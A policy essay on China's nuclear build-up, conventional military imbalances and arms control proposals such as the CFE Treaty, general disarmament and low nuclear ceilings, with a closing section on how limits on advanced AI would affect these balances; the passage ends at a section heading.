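China had roughly 410 warheads in 2023, according to an estimate cited in Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, and about 620 at the start of 2026, an increase of about 70 a year. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon thinks production slowed in 2024 but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Reaching 1,000 by the end of 2030 would require adding about 76 a year, close to the recent pace.

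The day after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said China would "catch us within 10 years" (Tang (2026), *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). China would have to add about 308 warheads a year to match the American stockpile of 3,700 in that time, which is more than four times its recent rate. Even if it doubled its recent rate, it would have only about 2,000 warheads by then.

American forecasts have been too low before. In 2025, the general then in charge of US nuclear forces said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate" (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*).

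China's defence ministry denies taking part in any nuclear arms race. In June 2026 its spokesperson said that China keeps its nuclear capabilities at the minimum required for national security (Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026)). This could be true even if the arsenal is growing, because China needs more warheads if it expects to lose more of them before it can fire them. But only Beijing can calculate this minimum, so other states cannot check whether China is keeping to it.

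### Explanations for the build-up

The white paper says China is improving its nuclear forces' early warning, command and control, ability to penetrate defences, rapid response and survivability. One would expect these improvements from a government that feared a disarming strike. China's choice of launchers is harder to interpret.

China has built about 320 silos in three fields in the north. The Pentagon thinks more than 100 of them contained missiles by late 2025, while SIPRI counts hundreds of loaded missiles by January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Two of the fields lie more than 1,600 km from the sea, beyond the range of a Tomahawk fired from a ship, which makes sense for a country that fears conventional attack.

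If precision weapons had been China's main concern, it would probably have done better to spend the money it put into silos on mobile launchers, which are much harder to find.

The silos fit better with a plan to launch quickly. The Pentagon believes they support an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire after detecting an attack but before the first warhead landed. China's warning system can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and raise the alert within three or four minutes, according to a summary of the Pentagon's findings by Erickson (2025). Warning satellites detect the heat of a large rocket and would probably miss a low-flying cruise missile, so the system seems designed mainly to guard against an American nuclear attack. Launching on warning also puts China's no-first-use promise at some risk, because if China launched after a false alarm,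 it would be the first to use nuclear weapons.

In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023) find from Chinese sources that Chinese strategists expect the United States to become more willing to use nuclear weapons on a limited scale as its conventional advantage in the region shrinks. China strengthens its nuclear force in response. On this account, China is building more nuclear weapons partly because its conventional forces have become stronger, which is the opposite of what the equaliser argument implies.

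Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that military planning explains most of China's nuclear expansion. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he traces it to a belief among China's top leaders that a larger arsenal will make the United States accept China's rise and treat it with more respect. China's display of several new nuclear systems at its 2025 military parade supports this view. If he is right, limits on missile defence would not be enough to stop the build-up, since they would not give Beijing the standing it wants.

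Many American analysts suspect a more aggressive purpose. A larger arsenal could discourage Washington from using or threatening nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, leaving China freer to use its conventional forces. The Pentagon thinks Chinese leaders could eventually see a full invasion as the only "prudent" way to take the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *China may see full attack as best unification option* (2025). But a purely defensive government would buy much the same weapons, because a missile that can survive an American first strike can both deter an unprovoked attack on China and protect a Chinese invasion force from American nuclear threats.

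### The balance in the western Pacific

Taiwan is about 160 km from the Chinese mainland and some 2,700 km from Guam, the nearest American territory with large bases. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* estimates that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China (roughly 2,800 to 3,700 km). This range includes Guam and every American base in Japan. China's navy has more ships than the American one, although American ships are larger on average and the United States has 11 aircraft carriers to China's three.

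China has also acquired a weapon of the kind it once feared from the United States. Erickson reports that the Pentagon now assesses that China has fielded a conventional version of the DF-27, a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km, and that an anti-ship version is also operational. The United States spent years considering conventional missiles with intercontinental range but never deployed one.

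China might still lose a war over Taiwan. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of the island 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The invasion failed in most runs, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and American losses usually included two carriers. The results depended heavily on the assumptions, above all on whether the United States could fight from bases in Japan.

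That game left out nuclear weapons. The same researchers included them in a later series of 15 games, described in *Confronting Armageddon* (2024). The teams playing China faced the greatest pressure to use them when their invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. War games cannot show what real leaders would do, but these are a reminder that China could still lose a war close to its own coast, and that its no-first-use promise would matter most if it were losing.

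American conventional power near China is therefore much less useful for coercion than it was in the 1990s. In the bargaining model, the stronger state can extract nothing once its chance of winning falls to 0.65, and few American planners would expect even that chance in a war on the Chinese mainland. The United States keeps a clear lead farther from China. Much of China's oil comes by sea through the Indian Ocean, where China has few bases and the US Navy could stop its tankers. A Chinese leader considering abolition would have to think about a distant blockade as well as a war over Taiwan.

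### Signs of a reversal

Some Americans now argue for nuclear weapons much as NATO did in the 1980s. *America's Strategic Posture* (2023), the report of a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress, concluded that American strategy would have to rely more on nuclear weapons if the United States and its allies did not build enough conventional forces for simultaneous wars in Europe and Asia. In 2010, by contrast, the Obama administration argued that superior conventional forces allowed it to rely less on nuclear weapons.

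If conventional weakness makes states hold on to nuclear weapons, the United States should be growing more reluctant to disarm and China more interested in abolition. American behaviour fits this fairly well. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises Washington for letting New START expire without trying to negotiate a successor and for turning down Putin's offer to keep to its limits. The US Navy is also developing a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, a programme Congress preserved after the Biden administration tried to cancel it.

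The timing alone does not prove that the conventional balance is the cause. The first Trump administration proposed the cruise missile in 2018 largely in response to Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons, and Americans who want a larger arsenal usually point to the growth of China's own. Trump talks about denuclearisation more than any president since Obama, and told Fox News that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons. He then said he would find it hard to make deep cuts. He told Reuters that giving up half of 4,000 weapons is hard "psychologically", a reason that has little to do with the conventional balance in the Pacific.

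China's behaviour fits poorly with the view that conventional inferiority keeps it from accepting abolition. Its conventional forces have improved enormously since the 1990s, but its support for abolition has stayed much the same while its nuclear arsenal has grown. Its declared support could hardly have risen, since China has called for complete prohibition from the start, so a growing interest in zero should show in what it is willing to do, such as accepting a freeze or revealing how many warheads it has. It has done neither. In a joint statement of January 2022, the five recognised nuclear powers named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. Xi mentioned this goal in his remarks at Shenzhen, but the declaration he issued with Putin and Trump left it out.

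One way to test China's intentions is to ask it for a voluntary promise to stay below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that limit even if it loaded every launcher it has, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. Beijing would therefore give up almost nothing by making the promise. A refusal would suggest that it wants to be free to build a much larger force, though agreement would not show that it wanted abolition.

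China's preference for more warheads may still be consistent with its growing conventional strength. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 5 per cent chance that the United States would use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a war over Taiwan. Abolition would reduce that chance to zero. If a larger Chinese arsenal made Washington more cautious and cut the chance to 1 per cent, the build-up would achieve four-fifths of the reduction in risk that abolition offers. China can build warheads on its own, whereas abolition would need the agreement of eight other nuclear-armed states and would bring foreign inspectors into Chinese weapons plants.

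## Proposals for reducing the conventional imbalance

A remedy for the conventional imbalance would not have to make the two sides equal. In the bargaining model, the stronger state can no longer profit from threatening war once its chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.65, even though it would still probably win.

Nobody knows exactly how military forces translate into a chance of winning, but a crude rule is enough to compare proposals. Suppose that each side's chance equals its share of the effective forces in the area of the war:

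p = stronger side's forces / (stronger side's forces + weaker side's forces)

| Change | Stronger side | Weaker side | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Both sides cut by a third | 53 | 13 | 0.80 |
| Only the stronger side cuts | 37 | 20 | 0.65 |
| Only the weaker side builds | 80 | 43 | 0.65 |

Equal percentage cuts don't improve the weaker side's relative position, which was the flaw in the one-third cuts that Moscow proposed in the early 1950s. To reach 0.65 by cuts alone, the stronger side has to cut more than half of its forces while the weaker side cuts none.

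### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

Governments have agreed to very unequal cuts once. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. Its main aim, according to the NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security, was to make a surprise attack less likely. Each alliance accepted the same limits on five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains:

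| Weapon | Limit for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Heavy artillery | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

By NATO's 1989 figures, the Warsaw Pact had to eliminate about 31,500 of its 51,500 tanks, or 61 per cent. NATO, which started with fewer tanks, had to make a much smaller cut.

Other rules governed how the weapons were distributed. No single country could hold more than a third of the total. The rules also capped tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in four nested zones, with the lowest limits in the centre of Europe, where an invasion would probably have started. Separate limits on the northern and southern flanks covered parts of Russia, and Moscow always resented them because almost no other country faced limits on where it could put weapons on its own soil.

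Members of the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty exchanged data on their forces and let foreign inspectors check it. By 2008 they had removed more than 52,000 weapons from their forces, mostly by destroying them, though the treaty also let them convert some to other uses. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE* gives two totals for on-site inspections, more than 4,000 and about 6,000. Even the lower total represents far more access to one another's bases than the two alliances had previously allowed.

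The treaty collapsed because it had set equal limits for two alliances, and one of them disappeared. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and most of its members later joined NATO. In January 2007 the treaty allowed the 22 NATO countries in it a total of 101,697 weapons and Russia 28,216. The NATO countries actually held 61,281 and Russia 23,266, a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

An adapted version, signed in 1999, replaced the alliance limits with a limit for each country and another for all the forces on its territory, including foreign ones. It also required a country's consent before anyone stationed forces there. NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russia objected that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had meanwhile joined NATO without any limits, because new countries could join only the adapted treaty, which was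 not in force.

Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in December 2007 and invaded Georgia eight months later. The Obama administration tried to restart talks in 2010, but they stalled the next year, partly because Russia would not accept the principle of host-country consent. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members suspended the treaty in response. In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, Simonet (2025) nevertheless asks whether the treaty could inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine. Simonet once advised the French government on the treaty and took part in efforts to revive it.

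Inspectors had little trouble counting tanks. The disputes were about alliances and Russian troops in other countries, and they would be at least as hard to settle in 2026.

A new treaty of this kind would address Russia's fear of invasion by land. It would do much less about American sea power, which the old treaty left out. Soviet officers argued in 1990 that NATO should also cut its navies, where it was ahead. In the treaty's preamble, the members promised to keep negotiating on conventional forces. They agreed to politically binding limits on troop numbers in 1992 but never added limits on ships.

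Asia has had no similar treaty. James Acton, in a report summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *A practical path to deep nuclear reductions* (2011), thought deep nuclear cuts would eventually require Washington and Beijing to accept roughly equal capability in the western Pacific. China has since achieved much of that equality through military spending, without any agreement.

### Why sensors and software are harder to limit

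Perkovich and Acton stress that American superiority comes largely from things that are harder to count than tanks. In the example, the stronger side cuts its forces from 80 units to 37, and p falls to 0.65. If better sensors and communications then make each remaining unit twice as effective, the 37 units are equivalent to 74 of the original ones, and p returns to about 0.79. The stronger side thus regains nearly all of its advantage without violating the treaty.

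Gormley, citing Dvorkin's account, reports a calculation from a Russian military weekly that an attacker would need 35 cruise missiles to destroy one silo if half its shots landed within 8 metres of the target, but only 14 if half landed within 5 metres. That 3-metre improvement, which might come from new software and which no inspector could see, is therefore equivalent to having two and a half times as many missiles.

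Inspecting a weapon's software would show a rival how the weapon finds its target, and so how to make it miss. A programmer could also change the code the day after the inspection. Satellites are easier to observe, but many also serve civilians. GPS guides civilian vehicles as well as American bombs, so the United States is unlikely to switch it off to reassure Russia.

Negotiators would probably have to limit the aircraft, ships and launch tubes that carry precision weapons, and accept that the weapons themselves will keep improving. They could lower the limits every few years to compensate, but they would have to agree on how much better the weapons had become.

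### Limits on precision strike and missile defence

New START counted long-range ballistic missiles, one kind of precision weapon, towards its limits whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Inspectors could therefore count the warheads on a missile without establishing what was inside them.

The US Navy had wanted to put conventional warheads on 24 Trident missiles, two on each of 12 submarines. Under New START these would have counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so each conventional missile would have meant one fewer nuclear one. The rule discouraged a large conventional force of this type, but it did not cover Tomahawks, and the United States argued that it did not cover boost-glide weapons either.

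Gormley suggested in 2009 that future hypersonic weapons might have to count as nuclear too, because they could in theory carry nuclear warheads. If a later treaty kept this rule at nuclear zero, it would ban these weapons, since no nuclear missiles would be allowed. That would address one of Russia's main complaints, but Russia would also have to give up its own hypersonic missiles.

By 2016 Gormley wanted the United States to give up prompt-strike weapons altogether. He doubted that intelligence would ever be good enough to justify firing one within an hour, and thought a rival that feared such a strike would want a similar weapon. If Washington insisted on having a few, he accepted New START's counting rules for them, but he wanted any larger force to count in full.

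Gormley examined a limit on where submarines carrying Tomahawks could go. He assumed that the four converted American submarines had to stay at least 200 nautical miles from any coast, and that their missiles could fly 2,500 km, much farther than the 1,600 km usually given. The missiles could then reach nine of the 14 areas where Russia based its nuclear forces. The other five contained 99 mobile missiles and 68 heavy silo-based missiles with ten warheads each, so 779 Russian warheads would have been out of reach of submarine-launched Tomahawks.

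The United States would give up little in peacetime by keeping its submarines behind an agreed line, but Russia could not verify that they stayed there. Submarines depend on concealment, so the US Navy would not report their positions to Moscow. The limit would also lose its effect on the first day of a war, because a submarine could cross the line in a few hours.

Gormley's ideas for missile defence relied more on cooperation. In 1998 Washington and Moscow had agreed to warn each other of missile launches, and in 2000 they decided to set up a joint centre in Moscow to exchange the data. They had worked out how it would operate, but disputes over tax and legal liability kept it from opening. Gormley thought opening it was the easiest first step. He also wanted American specialists to examine whether Russian radars could contribute to the defence of Europe. By one outside estimate, a radar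 in southern Russia, working with an American one nearby, could add three or four minutes of warning.

Gormley proposed extending a third project, the link between NATO and Russian air traffic systems, to cruise missiles. NATO and Russia had been building the link since 2002, with four sites on each side and coordination centres in Warsaw and Moscow, mainly to spot aircraft that terrorists had seized. Russia was good at air defence and could have contributed as an equal. The system passed its tests in July 2008, but the war in Georgia interrupted the project a month later.

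Joint warning could reduce the danger of a false alarm like the one in 1995. It would do little to reduce Russia's fear of a deliberate attack, since an attacker could stop sharing data or send false data. It also could not change how many Russian missiles American interceptors could stop. Gormley recognised this, and called a legally binding limit on interceptors the "purest form of reassurance". He wanted Washington to consider what limits it could accept on interceptors that hit missiles in mid-flight, and thought it foolish to put interceptors in space.

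In 2016 he added that the United States and NATO should slow the growth of interceptors that can stop long-range missiles and spend more on protecting airfields and command posts from cruise missiles. Such short-range defences would make a surprise attack harder without threatening Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. He also wanted two voluntary missile agreements to treat cruise missiles more seriously. One of them, the Hague Code of Conduct, then had 137 members but covered only ballistic missiles.

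Futter and Zala want American policy as a whole to stop treating missile defence and advanced strike weapons as compensation for nuclear cuts. A president would have to persuade Congress to accept both fewer nuclear weapons and restraint in building the systems meant to replace them, which no president has tried to do.

Limits on strike weapons and interceptors would help most while nuclear weapons still exist, by protecting the weaker side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. They would help less after abolition, because the stronger side could still win a war with tanks, ships and ordinary aircraft. But with fewer American interceptors, more of the weaker side's conventional missiles would get through, so the United States would suffer more damage if it attacked.

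Transparency also cannot address every Russian fear. Linton Brooks, a former American arms control negotiator, recalled a senior Russian official who worried that American special forces might blow up missile silos, a threat no inspection could rule out. Gormley concluded that offering Moscow restrictions on future weapons would be more useful than proving that present ones could not disarm Russia. As of late 2026, Moscow is refusing formal talks, so neither approach is being tried.

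### Restraint in military intervention

Political reassurance addresses intentions without limiting weapons. The most direct version would be a promise by the United States not to use force without the approval of the UN Security Council, except to defend itself or an ally. Russia and China can each veto a resolution, so the promise would give them some control over American interventions.

The UN Charter already more or less requires the Security Council's approval for the use of force, and governments break this rule. Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States attacked Iran without the Council's approval. Even approval may not reassure anyone. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, with Russia and China abstaining. The bombing continued until Muammar Gaddafi's government fell, and both countries complained that the coalition had gone beyond what they had allowed.

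Other states can see whether a state has kept such a promise only after it has had the chance to break it. The model gives a rough idea of how much trust the weaker state would need. Abolition is worth 10 to that state if it puts the risk of nuclear war at 1 per cent, and it would lose at least 15 if the promise were broken. With a loss of 15, it should accept abolition if it thinks the promise has more than a one in three chance of holding. If the stronger state could extract the full 45, that chance would have to be above 78 per cent, which is a lot to expect of every American president for decades.

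Restraint would also have to be mutual. Ukraine and Taiwan have more reason to fear intervention by Moscow and Beijing than by Washington, and Americans would be unlikely to accept limits on themselves while Russia was occupying part of Ukraine.

### General and complete disarmament

The most thorough proposal is for all states to give up their conventional forces along with their nuclear weapons. In September 1961 John McCloy, an adviser to President Kennedy, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, agreed on principles for doing this. States would disband their armed forces, dismantle their bases and eliminate their nuclear weapons. They would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed to maintain order at home and contribute to a UN peace force. An international organisation would inspect them, and no country could veto an inspection.

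One of the principles McCloy and Zorin agreed on applies directly to the conventional imbalance. It required the stages of disarmament to be balanced so that no state gained a military advantage at any point. The UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed their statement that December.

The Soviet Union and the United States then failed to agree on what balance meant. The first stage of the Soviet draft treaty of 1962 would have eliminated nuclear delivery vehicles and closed foreign bases. The American plan began with a 30 per cent cut in all major weapons. Each plan preserved its own side's strengths for longer, since the Soviet Union had the bigger army in Europe and the United States had more bombers, missiles and bases abroad.

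They had also disagreed about inspection before the principles were published. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons that states kept as well as those they destroyed. Zorin refused, saying that this would amount to spying on forces that were still armed. McCloy had the better argument for disarmament, because watching a state destroy 1,000 tanks does not show how many it has left. Zorin's objection also had some merit, since a complete list of a country's remaining forces would be very useful to anyone planning to attack them.

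SCRAP, the Strategic Concept for the Removal of Arms and Proliferation, is a recent attempt at SOAS University of London to revive the idea. It is led by Dan Plesch, who claimed in a study with Galileo that conventional weapons might disarm Russia and China. SCRAP would address the inspection problem by taking methods that governments have already tried, including those of the CFE Treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the UN inspections in Iraq, and applying them worldwide.

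The SCRAP plan is more practical than it first sounds, because inspectors already know how to count and destroy tanks and missiles. But they learned to do it under agreements on what each state could keep, and SCRAP would need such an agreement among nearly 200 countries. Workshops in Ukraine have also shown how quickly commercial drones can be turned into weapons, so inspectors would have to monitor a large part of civilian industry.

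If states actually carried it out, general and complete disarmament would remove much more of the imbalance than any other proposal, because the United States could not invade Russia with only a police force. It would protect small countries with large neighbors less well. Russia, for example, would need far more police than Estonia and could send them across the border.

### Stopping at low numbers

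A state with a small survivable nuclear force does not need p to fall to 0.65, because the risk of nuclear retaliation still deters an attack. Reducing arsenals to low numbers rather than to zero therefore avoids most of the problem. Acton's 2011 plan would have cut the United States and Russia to 500 warheads each and the other nuclear powers to no more than half that number.

The earlier example gives a rough test of these figures. In that example, a conventional strike destroys 67.5 per cent of the force and four interceptors stop each surviving warhead.

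| Warheads before the attack | Survivors | Get past 44 interceptors | Get past 600 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 162 | 151 | 12 |
| 250 | 81 | 70 | 0 |

Both forces would be adequate against today's defences. But 600 interceptors that worked this well might leave a state with 250 warheads without a deterrent, so a low limit on warheads requires a limit on interceptors too.

Verifying a limit of 500 warheads per state is easier than verifying abolition. A state that hid 20 warheads under that limit would increase its arsenal by 4 per cent, whereas the same 20 would make it the only nuclear power in a disarmed world. Inspectors would still have to count individual warheads in storage, which no treaty has yet required.

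Acton's numbers have also become harder to reach. China would have to scrap about 370 of its 620 warheads to get down to 250. That would leave it at half the American level, after years of insisting that the United States come down to China's. A common ceiling might suit China better, but India and Pakistan would then be free to build up to it.

Numerical limits may be the wrong place to start. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) argue in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* that preventing nuclear war depends more on politics than on the number or quality of weapons states have, and complain that many people in nuclear policy debates act as if the reverse were true. On this view, a ceiling of 500 that would be safe between governments that had settled their worst disputes might not be safe between governments close to war over Taiwan.

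Stopping at low numbers also leaves the danger of nuclear war in place. Such a war would be less destructive, but 151 warheads could still kill tens of millions of people. Supporters of abolition could accept low numbers as a step toward abolition, as Perkovich and Acton did in 2009, but a state that felt safe with 500 warheads might see no reason to go further.

### Conventional deterrents for the weaker side

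A weaker state can also reduce the imbalance by arming itself, which requires no agreement or inspectors. In the example, it reaches the threshold by raising its forces from 20 to 43. The stronger side would then need 172, four times as many, to restore its old advantage, so it has to add four units for every one its rival adds. The United States spends about five times as much as Russia but less than three times as much as China, so by this very rough rule the United States could keep its lead over Russia but not over China.

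The weaker side could also try to double the stronger side's war costs, which in the model works as well as lowering p to 0.65. Anti-ship missiles, air defences, mines and drones are useful for this because they can destroy ships and aircraft worth far more than they cost.

*The Substitution Fallacy* (Colby 2010) explains why this might not be enough. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, was writing about American forces. He agreed that precise conventional weapons had already taken over many nuclear missions, but thought they were least suited to the ones that remained. Some targets are too deep underground for them to reach. Above all, conventional weapons can never threaten the devastation that makes an enemy afraid to strike first.

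Colby thought this could endanger stability. Conventional weapons can replace nuclear weapons for destroying an enemy's missiles, which makes a first strike more tempting, but not for the devastating retaliation that discourages one. A state that replaced its nuclear weapons with conventional ones would therefore give up the capability that does more for stability.

His argument applies more strongly to Russia or China than to the United States, though he does not draw this conclusion himself. A state with weaker conventional forces would be relying on the kind of weapons in which it was behind, and its missiles and airfields would be among the first targets. Even a very successful conventional reply would sink ships and wreck bases but would not threaten the survival of the United States.

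The idea looks better in the model, because the weaker state only has to add 15 to the losses from war, not match the expected nuclear damage of 50. That would satisfy a government worried about losing a bargain over territory, but one worried about being overthrown would probably agree with Colby and want to keep the threat of devastation.

Colby also asked what kind of world would let states replace nuclear weapons completely. If politics had changed so much that no state needed to threaten devastating retaliation, he wrote, states would hardly need serious offensive conventional weapons either and could make do with something like Japan's Self-Defense Forces. His objection to replacing nuclear weapons with conventional ones thus leads to a position close to McCloy and Zorin's, although he was not recommending their plan.

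The neighbours of Russia and China would have the most reason to object to a conventional build-up by either country. Missiles that keep American carriers away from China also make it harder for the carriers to help Taiwan, and Russia has attacked Ukraine with precision weapons it might describe as a deterrent.

### The cost to American allies

Nearly all these proposals would make the United States less able to attack Russia or China, and most would also make it less able to defend its allies. Extended deterrence now depends on both nuclear weapons and conventional superiority. Abolition would eliminate the nuclear weapons, and the proposals meant to address Russian and Chinese objections would then reduce the conventional superiority.

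The Obama administration already faced this problem in 2010. Gormley points out that its nuclear policy relied on better missile defences and conventional weapons to convince allies that they did not need nuclear weapons of their own. The systems that reassured Japan and Poland also alarmed China and Russia.

In the model, the weaker state could make threats of its own if p fell below 0.35, assuming that it too would lose 15 by fighting. Neither side can profit from war when p is between 0.35 and 0.65, so a negotiator would aim for that range. But p differs from place to place. Suppose the United States has 80 units to China's 20 in the Indian Ocean, but 40 to China's 40 around Taiwan. An American cut of 54 per cent everywhere lowers p to 0.65 in the Indian Ocean. Around Taiwan it leaves about 19 units against 40, and p falls from 0.5 to 0.32. China could then profitably threaten war over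 Taiwan, which it could not do before.

Regional limits could in principle avoid this by cutting forces meant for distant attack and keeping those that defend allies. But ships can sail from one ocean to another in a couple of weeks, and many weapons serve both purposes. A Tomahawk missile in Japan could hit a Chinese nuclear base or a port where an invasion fleet was preparing to sail.

Acton's 2011 plan called on Washington to review threats with its allies and agree on non-nuclear ways to meet them. His more recent *Optimal Deterrence* recommends rebuilding relations with allies without letting them dictate what forces the United States needs. Allies cannot veto an American arms control treaty, but an ally that no longer trusted American protection could respond to one by starting a nuclear weapons programme. Japan and South Korea both have the industry to do this, and abolition would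 fail if either did.

### How the proposals compare

These ratings combine the invented numbers with a judgement about real forces. They assume that states keep to what they have agreed.

| Proposal | Effect in the model | Could it bring p from 0.8 to 0.65? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tanks, aircraft and other countable weapons | Lowers p, mostly on land | Possibly in Europe, unlikely at sea | The stronger side must cut far more, and quality can undo the cuts |
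| Limits on precision strike and missile defence | Lowers p somewhat and protects nuclear retaliation before zero | Not alone | Software, submarines at sea and future weapons are hard to check |
| Restraint in intervention | Leaves p at 0.8 but makes demands less likely | No | Later leaders can break the promise |
| General and complete disarmament | Removes most forces able to fight far from home | Yes, between distant powers | Almost every country must agree and accept inspection |
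| Stopping at low numbers | Leaves p at 0.8 but keeps the expected nuclear damage above 15 | No, but it does not need to | It stops short of abolition and needs limits on interceptors |
| Conventional deterrents for the weaker side | Lowers p or raises the cost of war | Yes for China near its coast, less certain for Russia | Neighbours become less safe, and the threat is weaker than a nuclear one |

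## How limits on AI would interact with other military imbalances

A government that expects artificial intelligence (AI) to make up for a shortage of ships or soldiers might refuse to limit it, much as a government may keep nuclear weapons to make up for a weak army. The two cases differ because a state that gave up advanced AI would still have its nuclear weapons.

Deep AI restraint means mutual, verified limits that stop or sharply slow the development of the most capable AI systems. The limits might apply, for example, to compute, the processing power used to train and run these systems. They would not necessarily cover the narrower software that armed forces already use, such as programs that pick out missile launchers in satellite pictures. Their effect on other military imbalances would depend heavily on whether they did.

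Besides restricting AI itself, a limit could deny a state the help it expected from AI in an area where it is weak, leaving that weakness exposed. But AI may also enlarge an advantage that a state already has, in which case a limit would protect its rivals. States would also compete harder in whatever the limit left free, from shipbuilding to nuclear weapons. The same country can both gain and lose from these effects, as this rough judgement of the balance in late 2026 suggests.

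| | Weakness that AI might cover | Advantage that AI might enlarge |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fewer ships than China, and a long way from Taiwan | Sensors, precision weapons and submarines |
| Russia | A much smaller budget than NATO's, and heavy losses in Ukraine | Large numbers of cheap drones |
| China | Weaker submarines than the American ones | Missiles and ships close to its own coast |

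### The payoff from war with and without AI

In the earlier bargaining model, the stronger state can credibly threaten war only if its payoff from war (expected winnings pV, minus war costs c, minus expected nuclear damage qN) is more than the 50 it already holds. All the states in this table still have nuclear weapons, and the numbers are again invented.

| | pV | c | qN | Payoff from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
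| No military effect from AI | 80 | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| AI strengthens the weaker state's conventional forces | 70 | 15 | 50 | 5 |
| AI exposes the weaker state's nuclear forces | 80 | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| AI does both | 70 | 15 | 10 | 45 |

Suppose AI has given the weaker state good autonomous weapons and cut its rival's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7. A limit that takes those weapons away raises the rival's payoff from war from 5 to 15. The weaker state has lost something, but 15 is still far below 50, so its rival still cannot profit from war. With these numbers, no conventional advantage would be large enough to make war profitable, because even a state that was certain to win would get only 100 − 15 − 50 = 35.

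Suppose instead that AI has helped the stronger state find its rival's missiles and cut the expected nuclear damage from 50 to 10. War is then worth 55 to the stronger state, and the weaker state has to concede at least 5 to avoid it. A limit on AI would lower that payoff back to 15 and remove the threat of war, so in this case the conventionally weaker state gains from the limit.

Limits on AI therefore leave the nuclear equaliser in place and may protect it, while nuclear zero removes it and makes war worth 65. If nuclear weapons had already gone, the weaker state would have to concede at least 5 with AI that held p at 0.7, and at least 15 without that AI. A state that had already disarmed would therefore have much more reason to refuse a limit on AI than one that still had nuclear weapons.

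A partial limit could be worse for the weaker state than no limit. In the last row of the table, AI helps both sides and the stronger state's payoff from war is 45, which is too low to make a threat believable. If an agreement banned autonomous weapons but not the tracking software, that payoff would rise to 55.

At p = 0.8, war becomes attractive once the expected nuclear damage falls below 15, so AI would have to reduce it by more than 70 per cent. If AI also raised p to 0.9, halving the damage would be enough. Whether AI makes war attractive therefore depends largely on how far it can weaken a nuclear force.

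### AI as a substitute for ships and soldiers

Ukraine is the clearest recent example of a weaker state using AI to compensate for its military disadvantage. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) reports several Ukrainian attacks with AI-enabled drones on Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Ukraine could not have reached most of these targets with its air force. But the software that helps a small drone find its target is far simpler than the most capable AI systems, so even strict limits on AI might not have affected these attacks.

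China may hope for something similar under water. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission in March that the stealth and striking power of America's attack submarines are unmatched. China is investing in uncrewed underwater vehicles and in an ocean-sensing programme called Transparent Oceans. Horowitz thought greater Chinese strength under water would make it much harder to deter China over Taiwan, though he called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public.

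A limit could also expose the United States. According to a 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, uncrewed surface vessels are cheap to build in large numbers, which makes them attractive to a navy with fewer ships than its rival. The advantage might not last, since China can also build them, and p changes only if one side gains more than the other.

AI might even help a country with a small nuclear force protect it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) suggests that uncrewed aircraft or submarines with nuclear weapons could stay out for months, and so survive an attack more reliably than crewed ones that have to return to base. Russia says it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could approach an American port without meeting a missile interceptor. Horowitz notes that people dispute whether Poseidon exists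 and how close it is to deployment. He expects most governments to avoid such weapons because they want full control over anything that carries a nuclear warhead.

In all these cases the link to deep AI restraint is weak. A state could keep improving its drones with ordinary software even if development of the most advanced AI systems stopped. It would lose more if it was counting on those systems to design weapons or plan campaigns, but there is no public evidence yet of how much such uses would change the outcome of a war.

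### The search for mobile missiles

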